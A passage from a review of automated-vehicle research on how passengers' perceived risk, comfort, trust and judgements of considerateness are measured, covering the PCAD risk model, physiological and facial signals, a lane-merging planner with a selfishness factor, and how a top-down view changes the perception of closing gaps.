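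These are good numbers, but the target is a squeeze trace, apparently from the same experiment whose traces the 2023 paper called unreliable on timing. The test shows that the method can recover a squeeze trace from three of its values, but not that either curve follows what people felt. All nine events were of one type, a car that merged and braked, so nobody has checked the other three types this way.

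The curves show why a single number per clip can mislead. In one clip the automated car followed another car closely throughout, and in another the car ahead suddenly braked. The peaks were almost the same, 5.41 for the close following and 5.11 for the braking, but the averages over the six seconds were 5.41 and 2.78. A passenger would probably describe these as quite different experiences, although the braking average depends heavily on the assumed shape of the bump in its curve.

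### A model of perceived risk, worked through for a car cutting in

Ratings are slow to collect, so engineers would like to calculate perceived risk from the movements of the cars. The 2023 paper by He and colleagues proposes a model called potential collision avoidance difficulty, or PCAD. It builds on a psychological theory by Ray Fuller, in which the feeling of risk follows the difficulty of the driving task. The formula is

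R = A × W

A is the smallest change in the car's velocity, in any direction, that would take it off a collision course. W = (v / v_ref)^α adjusts for how bad a crash would be, where v is the car's own speed and v_ref is a reference speed such as the speed limit. For the merging events, the team set v_ref to 27.8 m/s (100 km/h), and the best-fitting α was 0.52.

Suppose an automated car is doing 100 km/h when another car, doing 80 km/h, cuts in and settles 10 metres ahead. Both cars are 2 metres wide. The gap closes at 5.56 m/s, so the automated car has 1.8 seconds. Braking alone would require a change of 5.56 m/s. Steering alone would require the car to move 2 metres sideways in 1.8 seconds, which takes only 1.11 m/s. The best combination is almost all steering with a touch of braking. For a car straight ahead, with closing speed c, car width w and gap g, it comes to

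A = c × w / √(w² + g²) = 5.56 × 2 / √(4 + 100) ≈ 1.09 m/s

People also allow for what might go wrong. PCAD represents this by adding an imaginary velocity to each car, directed at the other one. With the values fitted to the merging events, these velocities average about 3.3 m/s for the other car and 0.6 m/s for one's own, which raises the perceived closing speed from 5.56 to about 9.5 m/s. A is then about 1.9 m/s. At 100 km/h, W equals 1, so R is also about 1.9. At a gap of 5 metres, R would be about 3.5.

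Without the imaginary velocities, PCAD, like time to collision, would register no danger between two cars driving 6 metres apart at 100 km/h. With them, R is about 1.2. When the team removed them, the model explained 58% of the variation in the average merging ratings, down from 90%.

The value 1.9 is a speed and has no direct meaning on a rating scale. The team stretched the model's outputs so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 10. An older regression by the same group gives a rating directly:

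Rating = 9.384 − 2.473 × ln(smallest gap) − 0.038 × years with a licence − 0.201 × braking of the other car + 0.470 for women

Braking is entered as a negative number, so harder braking raises the rating. If the smallest gap in the event is 10 metres and the other car brakes at 5 m/s², the predicted rating for a man who has had his licence for ten years is 9.384 − 5.694 − 0.380 + 1.005, or about 4.3. For a woman with the same experience, it is 4.8.

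For merging cars, the simple regression and PCAD both explain 90% of the variation in average ratings. PCAD does better when the danger may lie to one side. In a second dataset, where stationary obstacles suddenly appeared at various positions in front of people driving by hand, PCAD again explained 90% of the variation and the regression only 38%. When the team fitted PCAD only to the obstacle data, it still explained 79% of the variation in the merging ratings.

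PCAD did much worse against the risk curves inferred in the 2025 study by He and colleagues. On held-out events, its typical error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.51 for a neural network with 36 inputs. In 13 of the 27 events in which the automated car itself merged, PCAD's output correlated negatively with the inferred risk. In dense traffic, part of the reason may be that the 2023 version considers only one other vehicle.

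### What the ratings follow, and how much people differ

In the online study, the gap affected the ratings far more than anything else the team varied. The table gives each factor's effect size (η², roughly the share of variation in the ratings associated with that factor).

| Event | Starting gap (5, 15 or 25 m) | Cruising speed (80, 100 or 120 km/h) | Braking (2, 5 or 8 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
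| Car merges in front and brakes | 0.169 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.321 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| Automated car merges | 0.136 | 0.018 | 0.005 |

The figures for braking probably understate its importance. A small gap raises the ratings of nearly every clip, whereas hard braking can only affect the clips during and after it. Harder braking also shrinks the gap, so some of its effect may look like an effect of the gap. In the regression above, reducing the smallest gap from 25 metres to 5 adds about 4.0 points, and going from gentle braking (2 m/s²) to very hard braking (8 m/s²) adds 1.2.

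PCAD gives a similar result. Its fitted model multiplies the other car's braking by only 0.01 seconds, so even braking at 8 m/s² adds just 0.08 m/s to the closing speed. Braking raises the model's output mostly by increasing the actual closing speed soon afterward.

Closing speed seems to matter most while risk is rising. The online study measured how much each input contributed to its neural network's predictions. Relative speed, acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a crash together accounted for 42% of the total contribution when risk was medium and steady, and 58% when risk was at the same level but rising. The gap and the cars' speeds became more important again as risk fell. This is only indirect evidence about people, because the network was predicting an inferred curve.

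Yang and colleagues found that the acceleration of the car carrying the viewer had a significant effect on the ratings (p = 0.0045), while its speed did not (p = 0.092). They conclude that drivers are more sensitive to acceleration than to speed, but the two p-values do not establish that, because the difference between the effects could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also reminded participants to pay attention to distance and speed, so ratings that follow distance may partly reflect that reminder.

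There is less evidence on jerk. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports the exploratory analysis described in the first section, in which more jerk was associated with lower "safe" scores. The car in that experiment kept a constant 50 km/h, so the jerk came from steering. Drivers saw the jerk but did not feel it because the simulator did not move.

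The car's motion doesn't fully explain how comfortable people report feeling. In the knob experiment, an automated car turned a corner and stopped at a stop sign, in either a calm or a more dynamic style, and on some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Within each style, the car approached and stopped in the same way with or without the pedestrian. The pedestrian made no significant difference in the calm style but roughly doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style. The team attributes this to how much worse the consequences would be if the car failed to stop. Huang and colleagues built a similar idea into their model, which weights a pedestrian twice as heavily as a vehicle.

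Before the last four runs, the experimenters falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. This could have added to the discomfort, but they said it about both driving styles, and in the calm style the pedestrian still made no clear difference.

A model that explains 90% of the variation in average ratings can be poor at predicting one person's answer. PCAD's typical error on individual merging ratings was 2.25 points out of 10, and the regression's was 2.18. Someone with a predicted rating of 4.3 might well answer 2 or 6. Averaging the 23 ratings for each of the 18 merging events reduces an error of 2.25 to about half a point, which is why the averages look much less scattered. Gender and ten years of experience each shift the prediction by less than half a point, so most of the difference between people comes from something else, or from chance.

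Researchers often remove some of this variation before they test a model. Huang and colleagues report that their model predicted ratings with 87.91% accuracy, but they tested it only on moments when enough participants had pressed the same key. That accuracy applies to ratings that most people share, and it could be much lower for a passenger who finds the car frightening when others do not.

### When people could have acted

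If ratings reflect a real feeling, they should be related to what people do. The participants who turned the comfort knob also had a red emergency stop button within reach. All 32 knew about it and none pressed it, even though comfort fell significantly below its starting level in every condition. The button data alone would suggest that nobody felt unsafe.

The button and knob results are compatible. People probably press an emergency stop only when they expect a crash, and perhaps not even then if they know they are in a simulator, while the knob can record much milder unease. Most measures of reliance have a similar threshold, so drivers who never touch the brake may have felt anything from complete calm to considerable worry.

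Trust and reliance should match more closely when the automation fails, because the driver then has to act. George and colleagues put 24 drivers in a fixed-base simulator with a virtual reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. The automated car overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated trial, it failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to steer away to avoid a crash. In four trials, the driver and the automation steered together, each applying force to the wheel. In another four, the automation gave up control when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough, and resumed control later. After each trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt safe" and "I trusted the automated vehicle".

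One rating did match behaviour. The more the driver's steering force conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver agreed that the car had understood their intentions. In written comments, drivers also complained that the car resisted them.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether trust predicts reliance. Drivers had to steer away from the motorcyclist whether or not they trusted the car. The researchers had also warned them that the system might fail to detect objects and that they would need to step in, so a quick reaction could mean that a driver had listened to the instructions. Every automated trial contained a failure, so there is no comparison for measuring how much the failure lowered trust. A better test would give drivers a free choice after the failure, such as whether to switch the automation back on for an ordinary stretch of road, and check whether their trust ratings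 predicted that choice.

### Skin, heart, pupils and brain

Body signals are attractive because people can't easily fake them. One of the most popular is skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. The sweat glands respond to the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action, but they also respond to motion sickness and mental effort. A rise in skin conductance therefore shows that something has aroused the person, but not what.

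In the knob experiment, neural networks predicted the knob position from the previous five seconds of data. On data not used in training, the average error was 1.33 points with the car's accelerations alone, 1.66 with skin conductance alone, and 1.35 with both. Adding skin conductance to the accelerations therefore did not reduce the error, although it slightly raised the share of predictions close enough to count as correct, from 62.9% to 65.1%.

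The team then trained networks on all participants but one and tested them on the person left out. Predictions from skin conductance alone correlated positively with the ratings for all 14 people in the test, and significantly for 11. Predictions from motion alone were much better, but everyone had experienced the same few rides, so a network using motion could do well by learning what people usually felt at each point. Skin conductance couldn't benefit from that in the same way, yet it still carried some information about the ratings.

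He and colleagues (2025) compared their inferred curves with pupil size and heart rate in the nine simulator events.

| | Pupil size | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the peak of the signal and peak perceived risk, across events | 0.47 (p = 0.21) | −0.35 (p = 0.36) |
| Typical best match in shape over time (correlation) | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Events with a significant match in shape | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
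| Typical timing | 0.4 s before perceived risk | 2.5 s after |

The individual events cast doubt on the sequence the team considers plausible, in which the pupils widen first, people then report risk, and the heart responds last. The best match for the pupils ranged from 3 seconds before perceived risk to 2.5 seconds after it. In the three events where heart rate matched perceived risk significantly, it changed at the same time or earlier. In three others, the best match was at a delay of 3 seconds, the longest the team allowed, which suggests that the search found no real peak. With nine events, both correlations between peaks are weak evidence, and heart rate may be too noisy to check the ratings of a single event.

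Research on brain activity is also at an early stage. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* describes an experiment that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Passengers in a self-driving car went through phases meant to build, damage and rebuild their trust, and both their ratings and their EEG changed substantially between phases. The result is encouraging, but the EEG changes could also reflect attention or surprise. The paper adds that researchers seldom use EEG in cars and simulators because of electrical interference and because the caps are intrusive.

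Ratings and body signals are most likely to disagree when a situation stays unpleasant for a long time. The paper also cites a simulator experiment in which pupils widened and blinking slowed during sudden uncomfortable events, such as coming up fast behind another car, but body signals did not reveal situations that developed slowly. If this holds generally, a passenger who spends a minute too close to a lorry could give high risk ratings throughout while heart rate and pupils show nothing unusual. The rating would then be the better measure, because the body reacts mainly to change.

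### Why faces did not show fear

A camera that recognised fear would solve several of these problems, since passengers would not have to wear or do anything. The knob experiment tested this on the most uncomfortable ride, the dynamic style with the crossing pedestrian. Software classified each frame of the webcam video as neutral or as one of six emotions. The team could use data from only 24 of the 32 participants, because the others had given inconsistent ratings or the software could not read their faces reliably due to glasses, skin tone or a downward gaze.

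The software classified 15 of the 24 participants' faces as neutral throughout. Of the nine who reacted, eight were classified as happy at some point and four as surprised. Fear was never the leading emotion and accounted for 0.19% of the software's total confidence scores, compared with 92% for neutral. The paper cites an earlier experiment in a moving-base simulator with similar results, in which 94.3% of more than 31,000 images of passengers in critical situations were classified as neutral, 4.4% as happy and none as fearful.

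Software errors can't fully explain how little fear the program detected. It is relatively poor at recognising fear, which it tends to confuse with sadness or surprise, but counting all the sad and surprised frames as fear would still bring the total to only about 3%. The researchers also watched the videos and found no visible reactions that the program had missed.

People probably felt a moderate unease that does not show on the face, particularly when they are sitting alone. The six emotions also include nothing like "uneasy", and a smile could come from relief, nervousness or the fun of a simulator ride. It is possible, but less likely, that the knob was wrong and people did not feel unsafe at all. They knew that they were in a simulator, and many said afterwards that they had enjoyed it. But the ratings fell during cornering and braking, as expected, and skin conductance also differed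 between the calm and dynamic styles.

When people took the same ride again, their knob ratings stayed fairly consistent, but only one participant's face reacted as strongly as before. Of the others who had reacted the first time, half reacted less strongly and half did not react at all. By then they knew that a pedestrian would appear and that the car would stop, so the facial reactions may have mostly reflected surprise, while the knob ratings reflected how much people disliked being driven that way.

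## Judging whether a car was considerate: a lane-merging study seen from above

Ratings of risk and comfort describe how a person feels, while considerateness is a judgement about another driver's motives. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) asked people after each encounter with a simulated AV whether it had been considerate and whether it had driven safely. As the first section described, the safety answers were unclear, and the team blamed the top-down view.

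### How the AV chose its moves

In the simulation, two cars start in neighbouring lanes, and each has to reach the other's lane before the road ends after 100 or 200 metres. At the usual starting speed of 15 m/s, that leaves roughly 7 or 13 seconds. One car has to get ahead before either can cross safely, so the drivers must work out who goes first without talking.

A person drives one car and a planning program drives the other. The program can speed up, slow down, hold speed, steer left or steer right. Every 0.2 seconds it searches for the best sequence of moves for both cars over the next six seconds, makes the first of its own moves, and starts again. With five moves each, the two cars have 25 combinations per step. Even with steps of one second, that makes about 244 million possible sequences, so the search discards unpromising ones early.

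To rank the sequences, the program adds up a reward for each car. A car earns nothing in the wrong lane and between about 0.8 and 1 point per second in its target lane, with the most at the lane's centre. A collision costs 10 points. The program then combines the two totals:

R = αR_robot + (1 − α)R_human

The team calls α the selfishness factor. At α = 1 the AV gives no weight to the person's progress, and at α = 0 it gives no weight to its own.

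Suppose the program compares two plans. If the person goes first, the person's car spends four of the next six seconds in its target lane and the AV spends two. If the AV goes first, the numbers swap. Each second counts for one point, weighted by α for the AV and 1 − α for the person, so letting the person go first scores 2α + 4(1 − α), and having the AV go first scores 4α + 2(1 − α). At α = 0.4 the scores are 3.2 and 2.8, so the AV gives way. At α = 0.6 they are reversed, and the AV goes first.

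At α = 0, the AV's own progress doesn't affect the score, so never changing lanes scores 4, the same as letting the person go first. The program breaks ties at random, so the fully unselfish AV may start towards its lane and then turn back.

Both cars lose 10 points in a crash, so the joint reward falls by 10α + 10(1 − α) = 10 points for any α. Six seconds in the target lane are worth at most 6 points, so the program never prefers a plan that includes a crash.

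That protects only against crashes the program predicts. It predicts the person's moves by assuming that the person also wants to maximise the joint reward. At α = 1, this means assuming that the person cares only about the AV's progress. Bansal and colleagues think this mistake explains why the fully selfish AV did worse, even for itself, than the AV at α = 0.6. It could also cause close calls if the AV moves over on the assumption that the person will make room.

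### What the drivers did and how they answered

The team recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had a driving licence. Participants looked straight down on the road and steered with a keyboard. They were told to reach the target lane safely and naturally before the road ended, and a small window showed the distance left. The other car used its indicators to show which lane it was heading for. Nobody told the participants that the car was automated.

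After a practice run, each person drove 18 trials, with the road length and the value of α drawn at random each time. The team recorded 325 trials, about 54 for each of the six values of α, or about three per person for each value.

Both cars did best when the AV gave weight to both drivers' goals. The person's average reward was highest at α = 0.4. Their merging time was shortest at 0.6, significantly shorter than at 1. The table shows how often each car failed to reach its target lane.

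| α | Person failed | AV failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

The AV's failure rate at α = 0 is consistent with 24 failures in 46 trials, far too many to be due to chance. The differences among the other α values are much less certain. The human drivers' failure rates of 4.3% and 8.3% are consistent with 2 failures in 47 trials and 5 in 60.

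After every trial, participants answered two questions. The first was "Was the other car considerate of your goals?" ("No", "Don't Know" or "Yes"). The team explained that a considerate driver changes their behaviour for the benefit of other drivers. For example, a driver who meets a car waiting to turn left could be considerate by slowing down to give it time or by speeding up to get out of its way. The second question was "Did the other car drive safely?" ("No", "Safe Enough" or "Yes"). The team gave no examples for safety because it wanted people to apply the idea of safety they had developed on real roads.

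As α rose from 0.2 to 1, people called the AV considerate in a smaller share of trials, as one would expect if people notice selfishness. But they rated the AV least considerate at α = 0, when it planned only for their benefit.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people call a driver considerate only if the driver seems rational. In one trial they plot, the person had already changed lanes and the way was clear for the AV to do the same. The AV started to change lanes, turned back, and seemed to steer at random. The person could see from the indicator where the AV was meant to go, but could not know that it was not rewarded for getting there.

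A simpler explanation is that the AV got in the way. The human drivers also failed most often at α = 0, in 15% of trials (consistent with 7 of 46), compared with about 8% across the other values. That difference could easily be chance, but a car that wanders between lanes is a nuisance whatever its objective, and the question was about the participant's own goals. If people still called the AV inconsiderate in the α = 0 trials where they merged without trouble, its apparent irrationality would be the likelier reason, but the team did not report the answers for those trials separately.

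The safety answers showed no clear trend. Participants seemed to find the AV safe at every value except 0.8, and the team does not explain the exception. The team also reports no significance test for either question. The fall in considerateness ratings is therefore a plausible pattern in a fairly small sample, and nobody has tested whether the two sets of answers really followed different patterns.

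### Whether the view from above hid the danger

Bansal and colleagues concluded that safety was hard to judge in their set-up because the top-down view made people feel detached. They hoped later studies would use virtual reality. Their explanation is plausible, since someone looking down on a road is not where the crash would happen, but the study could not test it because all participants had the same view.

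People still gave different answers about considerateness when watching from the same view, so detachment would have had to weaken one judgement and leave the other mostly unaffected. This is possible, because it is easy to see from above who went first, while a near miss may look harmless.

It is also possible that the safety answers were right and the AVs were about equally safe. The collision penalty was the same at every α. The AVs also could not vary how gently they drove, because they changed speed by one fixed amount and moved sideways at 3 m/s, crossing a 4-metre lane in about 1.3 seconds. They could therefore differ in safety only through their timing and the gaps they left. The online study by He and colleagues showed that gaps have a large effect on ratings of risk, but Bansal and colleagues did not report gaps or collisions for each value of α. The program's mistaken predictions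 may have made some AVs riskier than others. If they did not, the safety answers should show no trend.

The safety question may also have hidden differences. Bansal and colleagues treat it as a measure of whether people felt safe, but it asks how the other car drove. Someone frightened by pressing the wrong key could still fairly say that the other car drove safely. Two of the three answers are also favourable, which may have left a better AV little room to stand out. The considerateness question had only three answers too, so the coarse scale can't be the whole explanation.

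Keyboard steering and harmless crashes may have weakened the answers further. A person busy steering with arrow keys has less attention for how closely the other car passes, and a crash on the screen has no real consequences. But the lack of danger alone does not make ratings insensitive to the gap. The people in the online study by He and colleagues were in no danger either, and their ratings still followed the gap closely, though they only had to watch and rate.

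The small number of trials is another problem. Suppose people would answer "Yes" in 85% of trials with the safest AV and 70% with the least safe. With 54 trials of each, a standard test would detect the difference only about half the time. This assumes the trials are independent, although each person contributed about 17 of them. "No clear trend" therefore does not rule out a difference that an engineer would care about.

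Another study offers some evidence against the idea that such views hide safety. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, showed people videos of two AVs, one of which copied the cars around it. The more closely those cars agreed, the more strongly it copied them. If three cars ahead all swerved at the same spot, it swerved too, even if it had detected nothing there. The other AV ignored what the surrounding cars did in this way. Landolfi and Dragan built their videos on a simulator by Sadigh and colleagues. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* describes the original simulator as top-down, so the raters probably saw the road from above.

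The videos covered four scenes. In the first, a stalled car blocked the lane and the AVs could not detect it. The ordinary AV crashed into it, and the copying AV followed the other cars around it. In the second, traffic moved aside for an ambulance, and in the third, everyone drove slightly over the speed limit. In the last, the copying AV followed three cars off the motorway by mistake. Raters responded to eleven statements, including "I would feel safe riding in this car". They gave the copying AV clearly higher safety ratings, but the reported statistics imply only twelve raters.

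The crash could easily explain that result, so Landolfi and Dragan ran a second study without the stalled car. Neither AV hit anything, and the copying one still scored higher on safety (p = 0.01), though by less. So people can give different safety ratings to cars in videos like these, but it is less clear that they were judging danger. Some said that the copying AV only "seems" or "feels" safer, and they may have marked the other one down for blocking an ambulance. Each rater also saw both AVs in the same scene and read an explanation of it, which makes a difference much easier to notice than in a random sequence of merges.

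The view from above may have weakened the safety answers in the merging study, but it is not the most likely main cause. The equal collision penalty, the identical manoeuvres and the small number of trials could account for the result without it. Bansal and colleagues could have learned more from their recordings by calculating the smallest gap in each trial and comparing it with the safety answer. If people called very close passes safe, detachment would become a more plausible explanation, though the coarse scale could also explain this. If close passes were rare, people had little danger to notice. A direct test would show people the same merges from above and from the driver's seat.

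### Asking more detailed questions about merging

Goto and Eder (2023), in *Would You Trust a Vehicle Merging into Your Lane?*, replaced the single three-point question with several longer scales. In their virtual-reality simulator, 25 drivers sat in a car following another at 4.4 m/s (16 km/h) in heavy traffic. An automated car in a lane that was about to end signalled to merge between the two. After each of twelve versions of this merge, participants rated how clear the automated car's intention was, how cooperative it was, how well it timed the merge, how reasonably it behaved in the situation, and how much they trusted it. The timing scale ran from −5 to 5 and the others from 0 to 10.

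In some versions, the merging car first had to brake to open a safe distance from the car in front, which moved it back towards the participant. Participants found it more cooperative and trusted it more when it braked gently (0.5 m/s²) than when it braked hard (2 m/s²). They also trusted the gently braking car less when it waited three seconds between signalling and braking than when it waited one.

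In Goto and Eder's study, people trusted both gently braking cars less when the merging lane was 100 metres long instead of 200, and they also rated the one that waited longest as less reasonable. Ratings of the hard-braking cars did not change significantly. Goto and Eder had instead expected people to forgive rougher driving when the merging car was running out of road. Gentle braking takes longer, and people seem to want the other driver to act quickly near the end of the lane. Considerate driving may therefore mean slowing down in some places and hurrying in others, much as Bansal and colleagues told their participants.

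Asking more questions did not always give more information. Ratings of cooperativeness and trust were strongly correlated, perhaps because one causes the other, or because people who liked a merge rated it highly on everything. Ratings of how clear the car's intention was did not differ significantly with the car's position, but participants more often refused to let it in when it signalled from close to their own car than from close to the car in front.

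In *Evaluation of the communication means of lateral driving dynamics*, Ehrhardt, Graeber and colleagues (2023) showed 68 people videos of a car joining a motorway, seen from the viewpoint of a driver in the lane it was entering. People rated slow lane changes as more cooperative and less critical, meaning less dangerous, than quick ones. They gave the best ratings on both scales to a change in the middle of the slip road. This agreement between the two ratings makes the split in the study by Bansal and colleagues look unusual. The results probably differ because a slow lane change is both more considerate and safer, while α changed who went first but not how the car changed lanes.

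*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* offers a broader set of measures. The closest to considerateness is sociability, a robot's ability to follow complex social conventions. The paper notes that no standard questionnaire measures this for encounters between AVs and human drivers, and suggests borrowing questions from robotics, such as "Is the robot's behaviour socially appropriate?" Appropriateness is slightly different from considerateness, because a driver who takes their right of way is behaving appropriately even though waving somebody through would be more considerate. Raters may not distinguish the two, though. In Landolfi and Dragan's second study, people called the AV "considerate" when it only copied the traffic around it.

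The framework's own case study used a controller that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2016. Bansal and colleagues had used the same controller as their selfish baseline, arguing that in their merging task it amounts to setting α to 1. In the case study, 20 drivers took part in pairs, wearing virtual-reality headsets that showed the road from the driver's seat. Each drove 40 merges, half against the other participant and half against the AV, but believed the other driver was always human. Throughout each merge, they used buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt.

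The AV did almost as well as a human driver on collisions and on who went first. There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the AV and 3 in 400 with a human driver, a difference the team reports as not significant. But participants felt safe less often with the AV and spent significantly longer looking at it. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours drove differently, and one described the AVs as "aggressive, reckless".

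The case study's clearer safety ratings do not prove that a first-person view reveals danger that a top-down view hides. The case study compared an AV with human drivers, while Bansal and colleagues compared AVs with one another. It also had 200 trials per condition and collected ratings during the merge. Any of these differences could explain the clearer ratings, and nobody rated the same merges from above.

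### A legible purpose and a visible cost

The low rating of the fully unselfish AV has a close parallel in a later experiment. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), 50 drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets met an AV at junctions with yield signs. One version of the AV never yielded. Another always slowed to a constant low speed as it approached the junction, then drove through. The third used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide whether to yield based on what the participant did.

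The always-yielding AV made drivers significantly more hesitant than either of the others. One said, "I didn't know if I was supposed to go or not", and another called it "pushy aggressive", because drivers who inch forward usually want others to hurry. The responsive AV was the most relaxing and the least stressful. Participants said little about it except that it was fine or comfortable.

Being allowed to go first does not explain these ratings, because people got priority more often from the AV that they found more stressful. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed the driving data from the same experiment and found that the person went first in 76% of the trials with the always-yielding AV and 58% of those with the responsive one. At the one junction with no clear right of way, the team's model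 of the drivers' accelerations also showed drivers hesitating when the always-yielding AV ended up crossing first. They set off early, then waited and braked, and then set off again.

Yang and colleagues did not ask whether the AV was considerate, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that people need to understand what a car is doing before they can take it as a favour. Roboticists call a robot legible when a person can infer its next actions and goals accurately and with confidence. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* describes a way to measure legibility. Researchers ask people during an encounter to predict the robot's next move and say how confident they are, and ask afterwards whether the robot did what they expected. Bansal and colleagues could have used these questions to check whether participants found the AV at α = 0 irrational.

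A legible car can still seem inconsiderate. The AV that never yielded was easy to read, and drivers hesitated no more with it than with the responsive one, but 20 of the 34 people who commented on it called it aggressive. To seem considerate, a car also has to appear to be doing something for the other driver, who can only judge that with some idea of what the car would have done otherwise.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, turned this comparison into a formula for a planner. They measure how much an AV inconveniences a human driver as

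max(0, C_human − C_alternative)

C_human is the person's cost, such as lost time or hard braking, given what the AV does. C_alternative is the lowest cost the person could have had in some other situation. The formula differs from the joint reward in the merging study, which counts all of the person's progress, whether or not the AV affected it. Sun and colleagues point out that a planner that simply adds the person's whole cost to its own penalises the AV for delays it did not cause, which could make it too cautious.

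They consider three alternatives: the AV is not there at all, the AV does everything it can to help, or the AV carries on as before. The choice of alternative can change whether the AV counts as considerate. Suppose a driver waiting to turn right loses 5 seconds given how the AV drives, but would have lost 1 second if the AV were not there and 6 seconds if it had carried on as before. The AV delayed the driver by 4 seconds compared with the first case, but saved the driver 1 second compared with the second. In a simulated right turn, the courteous AV slowed down to let the person go first under either of the first two alternatives, and drove on under the third.

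People who rate considerateness presumably make a comparison like this, but researchers rarely tell them which one to use. Two participants could give the same merge opposite ratings because one imagines an empty road and the other a pushier driver. Sun and colleagues tested their formula in simulations and on recordings of human driving, so it is unclear which alternative best matches people's ratings.

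The easiest sign that a car has departed from its own plans is a visible concession, such as braking when it had no need to. Ehrhardt (2025), in *Please let me merge*, reports that drivers prefer the other car to brake during a merge. The dissertation also reports that people inside the car that gives way accepted a small loss of speed to let another automated car join the motorway, but found the system less acceptable when the loss was larger. A car that other drivers find generous may therefore annoy its own passengers.

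The evidence that the car's sacrifice itself matters is weaker than the evidence that legibility does. A car that brakes loses time but also opens a gap, and people may simply like the gap. The fully unselfish AV shows that giving something up is not enough. In more than half of its trials it never reached its own lane, and in the trial that the team plotted, the person had already merged and gained nothing from this. A better test would compare two cars that leave the same gap at the same moment, one by visibly braking and the other because it was already driving slowly enough. If people rated the braking car as more considerate, they would be giving it credit for the time it lost as well as for the gap.

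## What a view from above removes and what it adds

Bansal and colleagues thought that watching the merging cars from above made people feel detached from them. Geometry partly supports this idea, because the same event looks very different from a driver's seat than from an overhead camera.

### How an approaching car looks

Suppose a driver is 30 metres behind a 1.8-metre-wide car and closing at 10 m/s. For small angles, the angle the car takes up in the driver's view is its width divided by its distance, 1.8 / 30 = 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. The angle grows at width × closing speed / distance², which is 1.8 × 10 / 30² = 0.02 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives the time to collision, 0.06 / 0.02 = 3 seconds.

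The width cancels out of this division, so the driver does not need to know the car's width, its distance or how fast the gap is closing. As the review *Optic Flow* explains, the psychologist David Lee proposed that people could use this ratio, called tau, to judge how soon something will reach them.

The cue works best when the gap is closing quickly. The driver model in *Adaptive driver following model that integrates perception process and driving behavior* (Piao, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes a typical error of 0.01 per second in judging how fast the image grows relative to its size. For the car above, this error puts the judged time to collision between 2.9 and 3.1 seconds. If the gap were closing at only 1 m/s, the true time would be 30 seconds and the judged time could be between 23 and 43 seconds.

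A camera fixed 60 metres above the road shows none of this growth. The table compares the two views as the gap closes at 10 m/s, with angles in radians.

| Gap | Time to collision | Driver's view: width of the car ahead | Driver's view: growth per second | Overhead: width of the same car | Overhead: length of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 3 s | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 20 m | 2 s | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
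| 10 m | 1 s | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 5 m | 0.5 s | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

In the driver's view, the other car's image grows 35 times faster when that car is 5 metres away than when it is 30 metres away. From above, the gap shrinks at nearly the same rate throughout, and nothing changes suddenly before the cars touch.

The overhead picture still contains the time to collision, because the length of the gap divided by the rate at which it shrinks is also 3 seconds. Bradley and co-authors, in a paper on how pilots use vision, describe a general version of tau theory in which people control the closing of any gap by sensing its tau. So a viewer looking down on the road could, in principle, judge the timing as well as the driver.

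The overhead viewer may be less alarmed, though, because approaching vehicles don't grow larger in the image. The review *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* describes this growth, called looming, as apparently the main signal that alerts drivers to a collision. Looming objects also capture attention and speed up reactions, according to *Emotion-gaze interaction affects time-to-collision estimates, but not preferred interpersonal distance* (2024). Timing an object that moves across the view activates brain areas that a head-on approach does not, according to *Delayed inhibition of an anticipatory action during motion extrapolation*. None of this research measured how safe people felt while watching traffic from above, so it is an inference that weaker alarm leads to higher safety ratings.

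A flat screen can still produce looming. In *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, people watched a picture of the back of a car and pressed a key when it seemed to come closer, which they could tell only from its growth. A small screen shrinks every angle in a first-person video by about the same factor, so tau stays about the same, but the image grows more slowly in absolute terms and may be less alarming.

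Drivers also misjudge time from the first-person view. Reinhardt and Bengler (2021) conclude from earlier research in *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* that tau is probably one cue among several. In *Camera–Monitor Systems as An Opportunity to Compensate for Perceptual Errors* (Wögerbauer, Hecht and Wessels, 2023), 18 students watched a car approach in a simulated rear-view monitor and pressed a key when they thought it would have arrived. Tripling the car's size lowered the average estimate from 2.87 to 2.40 seconds, although the true times were the same. When a normal-sized car was accelerating at 3 m/s², the estimates were 1.70 seconds too long on average. People seem to assume that the car will keep its current speed, and a view from above gives them no obvious reason to drop that assumption.

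### The sense of speed

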